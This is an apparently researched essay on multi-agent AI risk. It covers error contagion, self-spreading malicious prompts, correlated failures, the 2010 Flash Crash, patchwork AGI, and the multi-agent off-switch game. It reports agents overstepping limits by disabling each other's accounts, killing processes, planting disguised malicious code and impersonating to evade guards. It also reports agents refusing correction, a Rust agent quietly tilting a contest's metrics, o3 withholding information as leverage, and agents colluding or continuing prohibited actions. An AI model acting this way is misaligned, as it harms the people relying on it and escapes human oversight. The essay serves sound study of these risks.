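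R is the number of contacts an agent has multiplied by the chance that each contact adopts the error. If each agent sends its work to 20 others, and each recipient has a 4% chance of adopting a mistake in it, R is 0.8. With 24 contacts, R is 0.96 and one mistake reaches 25 agents on average. With 26, R is 1.04 and a mistake can keep spreading. When R is far below 1, extra contacts make little difference. Going from two contacts to four raises the average total only from 1.09 agents to 1.19.

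Agents can also notice an error and drop it. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, allow for this in their condition for early growth:

βρ > δ.

Here β is the chance that an agent adopts an error from another agent whose work it reads, and δ is the chance that it drops the error in a given round. ρ measures how strongly the network's connections can amplify an error. It is the spectral radius of the matrix that records which agents read whose work, and it equals k if every agent reads the work of k others. For one decentralised team, the researchers estimate β at 0.37 and δ at 0.025, so an error would grow even if each agent read the work of only one other.

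To test the model, researchers planted an outdated notice about a data source in one agent's instructions in each of six popular frameworks for building agent teams. In five of the six, every agent came to rely on the notice. Assigning some agents to review the work did not reliably stop it. In teams with a central supervisor, the spread depended heavily on where the error began. In one framework, an error that began with the supervisor reached every agent, while one that began with an ordinary worker reached 9.7% of the team.

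Agents are supposed to trust their instructions, so this was an easy way to introduce a false claim. When the researchers inserted a bare false claim as an ordinary message instead, it rarely reached the finished work.

### Ideas that copy themselves

Harmful instructions can spread too. Lee and Tiwari (2024) described malicious prompts that copy themselves from agent to agent much as a computer virus does. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, studied a version that relies on persuasion. In one experiment, pairs of agents exchanged messages and then kept no memory of the conversation except what they had saved in files. An "infected" agent tried to get its partner to save a message and pass it on at the next meeting. Some messages also told the agent to delete a user's files or run a script from an unknown source. The researchers had a language model rewrite the messages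 over many generations and kept those that spread best.

The message tends to spread when each agent meets more than 1/p others, where p is the chance of infection at each meeting. Agents that had saved the message in the file containing their basic instructions infected the next agent 55% of the time, so they would need to meet two others each, while agents that had saved it elsewhere succeeded 17% of the time and would need to meet six.

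These rates were easy to reduce. A short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost totally immune, and some warned agents persuaded infected ones to delete the message. When the researchers built a local copy of the social network Moltbook, their method failed to produce a message that spread through posts alone. They also found nothing that had spread very successfully on the real Moltbook. They call the risk real but currently limited. Anderson agrees that such spread is easy to mitigate for now, but adds that the result may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate realistic spread.

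Other work is less reassuring. *AgentWorm* (2026) projects that a self-spreading attack would far exceed the threshold for growth, but it assumes that every agent has the same number of contacts. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) study biases that pass between agents through seemingly unrelated text, which would be much harder for a filter to catch.

An agent may not need persuading to do harm if it takes over a job that has already gone wrong. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested four model set-ups on 20 tasks. Working normally, the agents took a prohibited action 0% to 5% of the time. When the researchers gave them a record of unfinished work in which the prohibited action was already under way and told them to continue, the rates rose to between 40% and 95%, higher than when the researchers asked for the same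 harm directly.

An agent that almost never starts trouble may therefore often continue it, and a test that gives each agent a clean start would miss this. The researchers generated the bad records with a modified model, so the experiment does not show how often agents would produce them unprompted, or that the behaviour would pass down a long chain. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) describes a better test, which measures how individual agents respond to errors and combines the results to predict how strongly errors will spread through a team.

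### A thousand copies of one mistake

Copies of the same model can fail together without any contact. Suppose 1,000 agents each fail on 1% of days. An average of ten fail per day, whether or not the agents are alike. If they fail independently, the daily number will nearly always be between 1 and 20, and a company can keep enough staff on call to deal with it. The chance that all of them fail on the same day is practically zero. If they are identical copies in identical conditions, all 1,000 fail together on 1% of days and none fail on the rest.

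Sameness is sometimes safer. If a single failure, such as publishing a master password, is enough to cause a disaster, the independent agents would cause one almost every day and the copies only once in a hundred days. Sameness is dangerous when a system can withstand some failures but not all of them at once.

Real copies fall somewhere between these extremes because their instructions and histories differ, but they can still behave very similarly. When Anthropic started 30 agents on the same game-building project at the same moment, 18 of them gave their branch (a separate line of work on the code) the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could talk to each other all settled on the same strategy, defected at the same time and lost much of their reward.

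Agents with similar habits can also exhaust a shared resource. Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. Agents with no other way to coordinate wrote programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,500 requests. At that rate, 22 programs could send 2.4 million requests in an hour. Asking more often makes sense for one agent trying to get ahead, but it jams the queue when all the agents do it. Although these agents were capable language models, a ten-line script could have caused the same jam.

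Sameness also undermines the idea that many heads are better than one. If c is the correlation between any two agents' errors, the forecasts of N agents are worth those of only

N / [1 + (N − 1)c]

independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) puts c at about 0.68 for agents running the same model. Ten such agents are worth 1.4 independent forecasters, and by the same formula a thousand are worth 1.5. In the experiment, a market of ten agents was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one agent working alone.

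### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, a collapse in US share prices temporarily wiped out nearly $1 trillion, according to UC Santa Cruz (2016). Trading programs far simpler than a language model drove much of the collapse. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the official timeline from two US financial regulators, the SEC and the CFTC.

At 2:32 p.m., in an already nervous market, a large mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs can buy and sell within milliseconds, bought many of the contracts and soon resold them, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, which made the fund's program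 sell faster.

A simplified calculation shows when such a loop sustains itself. Suppose each contract that the program sells changes hands m times within a minute. Those trades lead the program to sell another 0.09m contracts in the next minute, so 0.09m corresponds to R. If m is 5, the loop dies away, but an initial sale of 1,000 contracts still leads to total sales of about 1,800. If m is above 11, sales grow every minute until the program has nothing left to sell.

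In the most intense 14 seconds of trading, from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, according to the official report as quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. By 2:45:28, the E-mini had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes, and the number of contracts buyers were bidding for had shrunk to less than 1% of its level that morning. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied, and over the next 23 minutes the E-mini rose 6.4%.

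By then, traders who exploit price differences between markets had taken only minutes to spread the disruption to other venues, according to *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a CFTC commissioner. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) reports that the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and recovered nearly all of them in the next fifteen. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

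The US government later accused a British trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, of helping to cause the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders to mislead other traders and cancelling them before anyone accepts them. Aldrich and his co-authors studied the day's trading millisecond by millisecond. Fortune (2016) reports that they thought it "highly unlikely" that his orders could have caused the crash. According to FindKnowDo's *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010*, they blamed market conditions and one large, badly executed sale, which broadly supports the regulators' account. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last offers at each price and selling their own holdings as buyers disappeared.

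If Sarao did play a part, then a human strategist helped to start the fall, but the programs could still deepen it without understanding one another. Their one superhuman skill was reacting quickly, the kind of advantage the scale view emphasises. The crash is weaker evidence that such harm can be severe. Kirilenko and colleagues think such events shake some traders' confidence but probably do little to stop markets from directing money where it is needed, and a half-hour crash does not by itself show that permanent harm is possible.

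### Can ordinary engineering contain it?

Supporters of the strong capability view can accept all of this and reply that engineers already know to limit how often agents act, install circuit breakers and use a variety of models. These measures work, but only under conditions that are easy to overlook.

A rate limit caps how often each agent may send requests. Cutting the rate from 30 requests a second to one would have reduced Anthropic's 2.4 million requests to 80,000. But a limit on each agent does not limit the total. If a server can handle 100 requests a second, a thousand agents sending one each per second will send ten times what it can handle. The operator also needs a cap on the total, a fair way to share it out, and a way to tell whether fifty agents belong to the same customer. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on rules for sharing, though its success would depend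 on their instructions and on how readily the model cooperates.

A circuit breaker stops activity when a measurement crosses a limit. A five-second pause was enough for the E-mini because its price was visible to everyone and a short pause did little harm. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, says traders used the pause to enter new orders, which brought buyers back. But the pause halted only one market, and many shares kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend wider use of short pauses with coordinated reopenings. Other systems are harder to protect this way, because a false claim in a shared document has no price to watch and a hospital can't stop treating patients while its software recovers.

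Xie and colleagues built a safeguard for messages between agents. It splits each message into separate claims, checks them and sends false ones back for correction. Depending on the setting, it kept the planted falsehood out of the finished work in 89% to 94% of runs, compared with 32% when agents reviewed their own messages. When the software found false claims but did not block them, the success rate was 3%, about the same as with no protection. The strictest setting used about 57,600 tokens (the word fragments that models process) for each usable result instead of 12,700, and took 218 seconds instead of 92. It also needed a trusted source to check claims against.

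None of this helps if nobody knows the agents can reach each other. Wu and colleagues took a common tool for testing coding agents and started two supposedly separate sessions with its default settings. One session could read a file from the other when given its network address. Changing one setting blocked this access, but someone first had to discover that the access was possible.

Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74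 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions.

Such figures need careful interpretation because, as Jo (2026) points out in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, models may agree just because some questions are easy and others hard. This objection applies especially to the forecasting result. Two people who give every coin toss a 50% chance of heads will make identical errors without sharing any flaw. Matching wrong answers are better evidence of a shared weakness, though some wrong answers are tempting to almost anyone.

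Variety can also cause problems, as it did among the agents trained on different rules for making way for an ambulance. Anderson proposes using variety more narrowly, by having a group of models monitored by one from a different model family.

These safeguards are most convincing where one operator owns the shared system, sees trouble within seconds and can stop everything safely. All three conditions may be missing when the agents belong to competing companies.

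### Where ability comes back in

Even when no agent has a strategy, ability affects how far an error spreads. Suppose each agent with an error meets ten others, and each of them has a 15% chance of adopting it. The error then passes to an average of 1.5 new agents (R = 1.5). If a more discerning model halves that chance, R falls to 0.75 and an error reaches four agents on average, including the first. If the agents passing on errors then become twice as persuasive, R returns to 1.5.

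There is some evidence for both effects. Anthropic had models choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 kept choosing correctly about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of two weaker models fell to 62%. Evidence for the other effect comes from Xie and colleagues, who wrapped their false claim in phrases such as "per company policy", which an agent could use without being a brilliant persuader. In five of the six frameworks, this raised the share of tasks with a corrupted result from near zero, in most cases, to between 85% and 100%.

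General capability is a poor guide to whether an agent will resist self-spreading instructions. Papadopoulos and colleagues found GPT-5.4 about as susceptible to theirs as Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small, cheap model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to pass the instructions on even when they were in its own instruction file, and warned its partner instead. Low capability can occasionally protect an agent. DeepSeek V3.2 never recorded one of the ideas in its memory, apparently because it wasn't competent enough.

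Greater ability makes shared failures rarer but not smaller. Suppose a thousand identical copies of a model fail together on 1% of days. If a better model cuts that to 0.1%, all thousand copies still fail at once on those days, and by then their owners may have come to rely on them for more important work.

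## Can a group do what none of its members can?

Adding more agents can multiply skill as well as mistakes. If a group can gain abilities that its members lack, limiting what each agent can do does not limit what the group can do. A company might show that its model cannot carry out a major cyberattack, release the model, and then discover that a thousand copies working together can. Anderson finds that companies hardly test for this. Apart from some basic tests of Claude Opus 5, the only multi-agent test he found in their published reports on new models was Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses. Attackers have already split harmful work among agents so that each piece looks harmless.

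### Patchwork AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do any task people routinely do. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that the first such system might be a "patchwork AGI", a network of narrower agents that make up for each other's missing skills.

In one example, a group of agents produces a financial report that none of them could have produced alone. One agent takes the request and divides it up. Another searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the revenue and profit figures, and a fourth runs code to find trends. The first agent then writes the summary.

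The agents in this example differ mainly in their tools. A single agent with a search engine, a document reader and permission to run code could probably write the whole report. So the example shows that a group can get around limits on its members' tools, but not that it can solve problems that would be too hard for any one member even with every tool.

The economic argument is stronger. The best models cost too much for most jobs, so companies will buy cheaper agents that are good enough, along with software that sends each job to a suitable one. Agents could also buy skills from each other, with prices doing some of the work of a manager. For this to add up to general ability, several things have to be true:

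- The agents have all the necessary skills between them. People could fill some gaps, and Tomašev and colleagues still count the result as patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the goals and hire people only for narrow jobs.
- Agents can find each other and exchange work, which requires directories and shared technical standards.
- Hiring an agent is cheap and easy. Otherwise, the network stays sparse and general ability arrives later.
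- Someone or something divides large tasks well. This could be a coordinating agent, or the agents might manage it among themselves.

Dividing tasks well may itself require a lot of ability. Tomašev and colleagues think general ability could arrive suddenly if someone added a better coordinator to an existing network. If that coordinator were a single highly capable agent, the capability view would be partly right even about a patchwork.

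Tomašev and colleagues present patchwork AGI as a hypothesis about future networks. They would recognise it by its ability to routinely solve problems that no member could solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects, but they warn that there might be no clear moment when it arrives. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, go further and argue from mathematical models that systems of specialised agents are necessary for general ability. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that a network might be easier to govern than a single powerful model, because overseers can watch and slow the traffic between agents more easily than they can interpret one model's internal workings.

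### When the majority beats its members

The simplest way to combine agents is to have them vote. Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right with probability p, independently of the others. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are, so its chance of being right is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

If p is 0.6, this comes to 0.216 + 0.432, or about 65%. The same method gives the results for larger groups:

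| Number of voters | Majority right if each is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

A group of 101 agents deciding by majority vote can be superhuman at answering two-option questions even if each member gets only 60% right and the best human expert gets 95% right. This is an example of Condorcet's jury theorem. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (2026) explains that the theorem assumes voters choose independently between two options and are all equally competent. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes more accurate as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%. Below 50%, adding voters makes the majority less accurate.

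Voting can also keep a long job on track. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves, so an agent that gets 99.9% of moves right would make about a thousand mistakes. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, asked a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for each move several times and accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of any other. If there is only one plausible wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

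1 / [1 + ((1 − p)/p)³].

When p is 0.999, the chance of choosing a wrong move at each step is about one in a billion, and the chance of any mistake in the whole puzzle is about one in a thousand. The system solved the puzzle without a mistake. If p were 0.4, the same rule would choose the right move only 23% of the time.

The group gained reliability, but it did not have to work out how to solve the puzzle, because the researchers divided the task into single moves and included a winning strategy in every prompt. They also discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, partly because such answers were a sign of mistakes that several votes might share.

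Shared mistakes can remove most of this benefit, even when the voters are different models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority vote was right 72% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. A majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

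The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so by the formula used earlier for forecasters, the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Two judges who settle disagreements by tossing a coin are no more accurate than one, so the panel's small gain is unsurprising. However, Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the majority view of 100 people. Some questions divided those people, so the models may sometimes have shared a reasonable interpretation rather than a mistake.

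Majority voting cannot correct a weakness that all members share, even in a huge group. Suppose agents get 70% of ordinary questions right but only 20% of trick questions, and a fifth of the questions are tricks. Each agent is right 60% of the time overall. A very large group will get nearly all the ordinary questions right and nearly all the trick questions wrong, so its score can't rise much above 80%. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that as the group grows, the chance that the majority is wrong approaches the chance that a shared cause has pushed its members' accuracy below 50%.

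### Dividing up a search

Agents may gain more by dividing up work than by voting, where they all do the same work. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted 20 contradictions in each of 16 collections of software documentation and asked agents to find them. The agents used Qwen3.5-9B, a small 9-billion-parameter model. No one assigned them roles, but they could post notes to a shared store and search it, and notes that others had built on appeared higher in the results. A single agent found 4.1% of the contradictions, 16 agents found 29.4%, and 128 found 50.9%.

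Some of this gain comes from extra effort rather than cooperation. Four agents that shared notes found 10.0% of the contradictions, while four working separately found 8.1%. False reports also didn't lower a group's score, which may have helped larger groups. Sharing notes helped more on questions whose answers were scattered across many web documents. Four agents answered 55.1% of these correctly when they shared notes and 46.8% when each could read only its own. In groups of eight, 24% of correct answers drew on a key document that another agent had found and the answering agent had never opened, compared with 9% in pairs.

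The results also depended on the group's design and the model's ability. In two designs that fed the group's output to every agent, groups of up to 128 small agents found at most 7% of the contradictions. With shared notes, eight copies of Claude Sonnet 5 found 57.5% in collections twice as large. They did better on these harder collections than 128 small agents did on the smaller ones.

Qi and colleagues found that adding an agent that always failed did little harm to the note-sharing group. No other agent was waiting for its work, and the other agents' notes stayed in the store. If a harmful group worked this way, shutting down a few members might achieve little unless people also removed the notes. A group with a central coordinator was more fragile and lost more than half its score when each agent was absent for an average of a fifth of its steps.

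Adding agents often makes a group perform worse. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy on logical reasoning fell by 27% as the group grew from one agent to eight. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes two coding models that did worse together than one did alone.

Agents also use computing power to communicate. According to *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), a fixed budget leaves each agent too little for its own reasoning once there are more than three or four. In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues compared 260 set-ups with equal budgets and found that adding agents is unlikely to help once a single agent does well enough at a task. Testing one agent may therefore be most misleading about what a group can do when that agent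 is mediocre, because it has more to gain from working with others.

### Looking for security flaws

Anthropic tested cooperation on a task closer to a real attack. It gave 45 agents running Claude Mythos Preview a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. The group found 266 flaws, while independent agents, each assigned to a section of the code, found 21.

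These totals exaggerate the benefit of cooperation because the group used 27 million tokens and the independent agents used 6.5 million. The group still found about ten flaws per million tokens, compared with about three for the independent agents. But the independent agents had been told to look in the core code, and roughly half of the group's finds were outside it. Within the core code, the two methods found similar numbers of flaws per token. The group also missed 9 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found.

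The group may have benefited from choosing where to look. Its members built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Independent agents with the same freedom might have searched just as well. A fairer test would give two sets of agents the same code, budget and freedom, but give only one set the forum. The choice of model seems to have mattered too, since a cooperating group running Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

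Anderson expects cooperation to help more in real attacks, where agents working in parallel can do more before defenders respond. He thinks the agents that attacked Hugging Face might have failed if they hadn't shared methods. One agent could also tell another to look for a particular weakness that neither would have exploited alone.

### Putting scattered facts together

In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two investments or two job candidates. The facts that all four agents knew favored the wrong option, while the facts that only one agent knew favored the right one. For example, all four might know that one candidate has the better degree, while each knows of a different project, unknown to the rest, that the other candidate rescued. The agents discussed the choice and then voted.

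Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time over 400 trials. Groups running other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, worse than a coin toss. The shared facts had put these agents on the wrong side of the voting threshold, and discussion usually didn't correct this. Single agents with all the facts scored near 100%.

The Mythos 5 groups did something that their members could not reliably have done with only their own facts. But one agent with all the facts did better still, so this was not a gain in reasoning ability. The result gives some support to Drexler's proposal to show each system only the information it needs, since most of these groups failed to put together the facts that the experimenters had divided among them. That protection may weaken as models improve. The test was also designed so that the facts everyone knew pointed to the wrong answer, and groups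 should do better when those facts point to the right one.

### Accepting correction alone but not together

A group can also lack a safety property that each of its members has. An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. In the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, an agent can act, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. If the agent thinks its plan is equally likely to gain 10 or lose 6, it expects to gain 2 on average by acting. It expects to gain 5 on average by waiting, because a sensible person will approve the plan if it is good and block it if it is bad. An agent that is unsure what people want therefore has a reason to wait.

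Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, show that two agents may both refuse to wait even if each would wait when alone. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues imagine two countries whose cyber-defence systems detect the same threat. The payoffs are as follows, with the row system's first:

| | Other acts | Other waits | Other switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
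| Act | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| Wait | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| Switch off | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If the other system is off, a system gets 5 from waiting and 4 from acting, so on its own it waits and accepts correction. If the other system acts, it gets 2 from waiting and 3 from acting. Both acting is therefore stable, even though each would get more if both waited. If the other system acts with probability q and otherwise waits, a system gets 4 − q on average from acting and 6 − 4q from waiting, so it will act and ignore its supervisors if it estimates that q is above two-thirds.

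These countries are rivals, but the problem can also arise between agents that work for the same person. In the later version, Agrawal and colleagues describe two agents that each control an advertising campaign for the same firm. A manager can stop either campaign but sometimes makes the wrong choice. Each agent expects its own campaign to make money and the other's to lose money. If an agent waits, the manager might run only the other campaign, so both agents launch without asking. One of them then expects the firm to lose 0.10, although it would have expected a gain of 0.39 if both had waited.

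With the other agent switched off, each agent in this example expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from acting, so it only barely accepts correction. But Agrawal and colleagues report finding the same failure under many other assumptions about how the agents' actions combine. If the value of acting together is just the sum of the values of acting separately, however, agents that accept correction alone will also accept it in a group of any size. The other agents then add the same amount to each of an agent's options, which doesn't change which option is best. This condition would not hold for campaigns that share a budget, and it may often fail for agents that share a server or a market.

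The examples of failure involve only two agents, which choose at the same moment and cannot communicate. Talking might help them agree to wait, though it would also let them mislead each other. Each agent needs some expectation about what the other will do, but it doesn't need to predict this well. In the cyber-defence example, a system stops waiting for approval if it believes, even mistakenly, that the other system will probably act.

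## Do stronger models behave better or worse together?

If multi-agent risk rises with ability, replacing weak agents with stronger ones in the same setting should make outcomes worse. Several 2026 experiments tried this, with mixed results.

### Three agents and one server

Anthropic had three copies of the same model rewrite the same Python program, which ran on a shared server, but told each one to use a different language, such as Rust, TypeScript or Go. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed. The researchers watched for four hours and ran the experiment 120 times with each model.

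Every model tested started a fight. The agents quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose, and retaliated. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly found and killed the others' processes, and planted malicious code that looked like another agent's work. One copy of Opus 4.6 planned to make its Rust program identify itself as the TypeScript version so that the TypeScript agent's automatic guard would leave it alone.

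Some runs ended by force, usually because one agent locked the others out of the server. Others ended when all but one agent gave up, or when all three accepted a truce. The rest were still unsettled after four hours.

The stronger models reached a truce far more often. With Mythos 5, about 118 of 120 runs (98%) ended in one. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models ended within two hours. In many of the truces, the agents realised that the others had conflicting instructions rather than hostile intentions. They apologised in shared files, removed their malicious code and asked for a person to step in.

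However, the Mythos models often locked the other agents out first and made peace afterwards, so the 98% appears to include runs that one agent had already won by force. Anthropic concludes that models that are better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating, and can take forceful action sooner. An hour-long lockout that is harmless on a test server might cause irreversible harm on a hospital's server.

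Some truces were worrying in themselves. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a tournament, comparing the program's performance in each language and keeping the winner. In one of these, the Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but would probably favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The other two agents eventually handed over the code and abandoned their instructions. At least two of the three had to give way, but the agents decided which ones without any human say, through a contest that one of them had tilted. They also made a binding deal and kept it, which is one of the skills a dangerous alliance would need, according to the capability view.

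### Spotting a liar

The fight over the server began with too much suspicion. Anthropic's route-choosing test, in which one of four scouts sometimes lied, measured too much trust. The scouts were scripts, and the researchers never told the model that any of them might be unreliable. The model could work it out because the scouts' reports overlapped. If two scouts say a road is fast and a third says it is slow, the model has reason to suspect the third.

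The researchers compared each model with a simple rule that believes every report and with an ideal player that knows which scout is lying. Newer models closed more of the gap between the two, and the models ranked in the same order in four scenarios. Greater ability, or at least being newer, directly helped the models.

Mythos 5 also did best in the scattered-facts test, where a group often has to believe the one member who knows something important. Anthropic points out that more suspicion helps against a liar but hurts when a lone dissenter is right. Mythos 5 therefore can't have done well on both tests just by being more suspicious. But the lying scout never adapted. If a stronger model had played the liar, it might have lied only about things no other scout could see.

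### Eighty agents build a game

Anthropic also varied the models' ability and the number of agents in the same experiment. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. The researchers tried five models and three sets of instructions: one let the agents form their own teams, one prescribed the types of team, and one put a "CEO" in charge. The instructions made little difference, and the games were all bad.

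The share of proposed changes that made it into the common code did differ. It fell as the groups grew, steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In groups of 80, agents running these models proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively but completed few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Agents running newer models completed most of theirs.

Eighty agents form about 70 times as many pairs as ten do, so they have far more chances to interfere with each other. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview coped mostly by avoiding each other, and the typical agent wrote nearly all the code in the files it worked on. Working separately suits a game with many separate parts, but it would not have helped the three agents rewriting one program.

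Only Sonnet 5 combined a high completion rate with a fair amount of shared work. Sonnet models are smaller than Opus models, but Sonnet 5 was the newest of the five models, so recent training may have mattered more than size.

The experiment supports the idea that the models' ability and the number of agents interact. Testing only ten agents would have made the older models look better than they were in large groups, and testing only one model would not have shown how much the effect of crowding depends on the model. The harm was again wasted work, but the same improvement would also help a large group of agents pursue goals that people did not share.

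### When helping costs nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* gives the clearest case of a stronger model doing worse. Ten copies of a model played a game for 20 rounds. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held at first. Agents could see who held what, ask for it and send copies at no cost. They were told to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue. A simple program completed about 204 tasks by asking for everything it needed, sending everything others asked for and handing in finished tasks. OpenAI's o3 completed 17% as many, while the weaker o3-mini completed 50%.

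An agent might do badly in this game because it can't play well or because it won't help. To tell these apart, the experimenters automated half of the exchange at a time. In one version, software made all the requests, so the agents mainly had to send what others needed. A willing agent should do well at this. In the other version, software answered every request honestly, so the agents only had to ask for the right pieces and hand in their tasks. A competent agent should do well at that. The table shows some of the results as a share of the best possible total:

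| Model | Normal game | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash seems to have been willing to share information but not very competent, whereas o3 seems to have been reluctant to share despite its competence. The models' private notes support this reading of o3. About 39% of its notes explicitly mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, compared with none of the notes by Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although it would have lost nothing by sending it. When the experimenters gave agents a bonus worth 10% of a task for each piece they sent, o3's output nearly tripled to about half of the best possible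 total, roughly what o3-mini achieved without a bonus.

The comparison between o3 and o3-mini is weaker evidence than it first appears. When requests were automated to isolate willingness, the two models scored almost the same, 15% and 17%. O3-mini's drop from 50% in the normal game to 17% is also odd, because it had answered about 95% of its teammates' requests in the normal game. The software may have caused the drop by asking every holder for every missing piece in every round, which was more than the agents could keep up with. If so, the scores depended on how many requests the agents could handle as well as on their willingness.

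Across the eight models in the study, the correlation between general ability and performance was 0.16, close to zero. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The experiment shows that a more capable model can cooperate worse than a less capable one, but not that ability makes no difference in general. The best performer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was also a capable model.

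### Private channels and favours

Agents can also cooperate in a harmful way, when two of them help each other at their team's expense. *Colosseum* tested for this by giving two randomly chosen team members a private channel, without suggesting they use it against the others. In the main setting, the agents divided up software tasks, and the pair could try to keep the most convenient ones. The researchers measured how far each agent fell short of its best available result, and whether the pair had a smaller shortfall than their teammates.

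Larger models tended to gain less from the private channel than smaller ones. This is only weak evidence against the capability view, because it is not clear that the channel caused much collusion. The pair's advantage rose for 11 of 19 models, about as many as expected by chance, and the average rise was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The channel had a clearer effect on what agents said. A language model rated their messages for signs of collusion on a scale from 0 to 5, and the scores averaged about half a point higher with the channel.

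The small model GPT-4.1 mini did gain a significant advantage when the researchers ran it 50 times, but they had picked it because it had already shown a large gain. The private channel also gave the pair more room to talk, so some of the gain may have come from better planning rather than secrecy.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, suspect that collusion will become more common as agents become more capable. Their evidence comes from three sellers who set prices and exchanged public messages for ten rounds. The sellers colluded in one of five runs with basic instructions, in none when also told to value long-term returns, and in three when the researchers added a patient, reward-seeking persona. These differences come from the instructions, so the link with capability is only a hypothesis.

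Another of their experiments shows how much the rules can matter. Three agents shared a computer with 20 hours of cheap time, and each needed ten hours to finish its job. An agent that completed a stage could move another agent to the front of the queue. When this favour was free, two agents tended to trade it until they had used up the cheap hours, and the third could not finish. When the favour cost $80, the alliance between the two agents was brief, even though the fee did not make any agent less capable.

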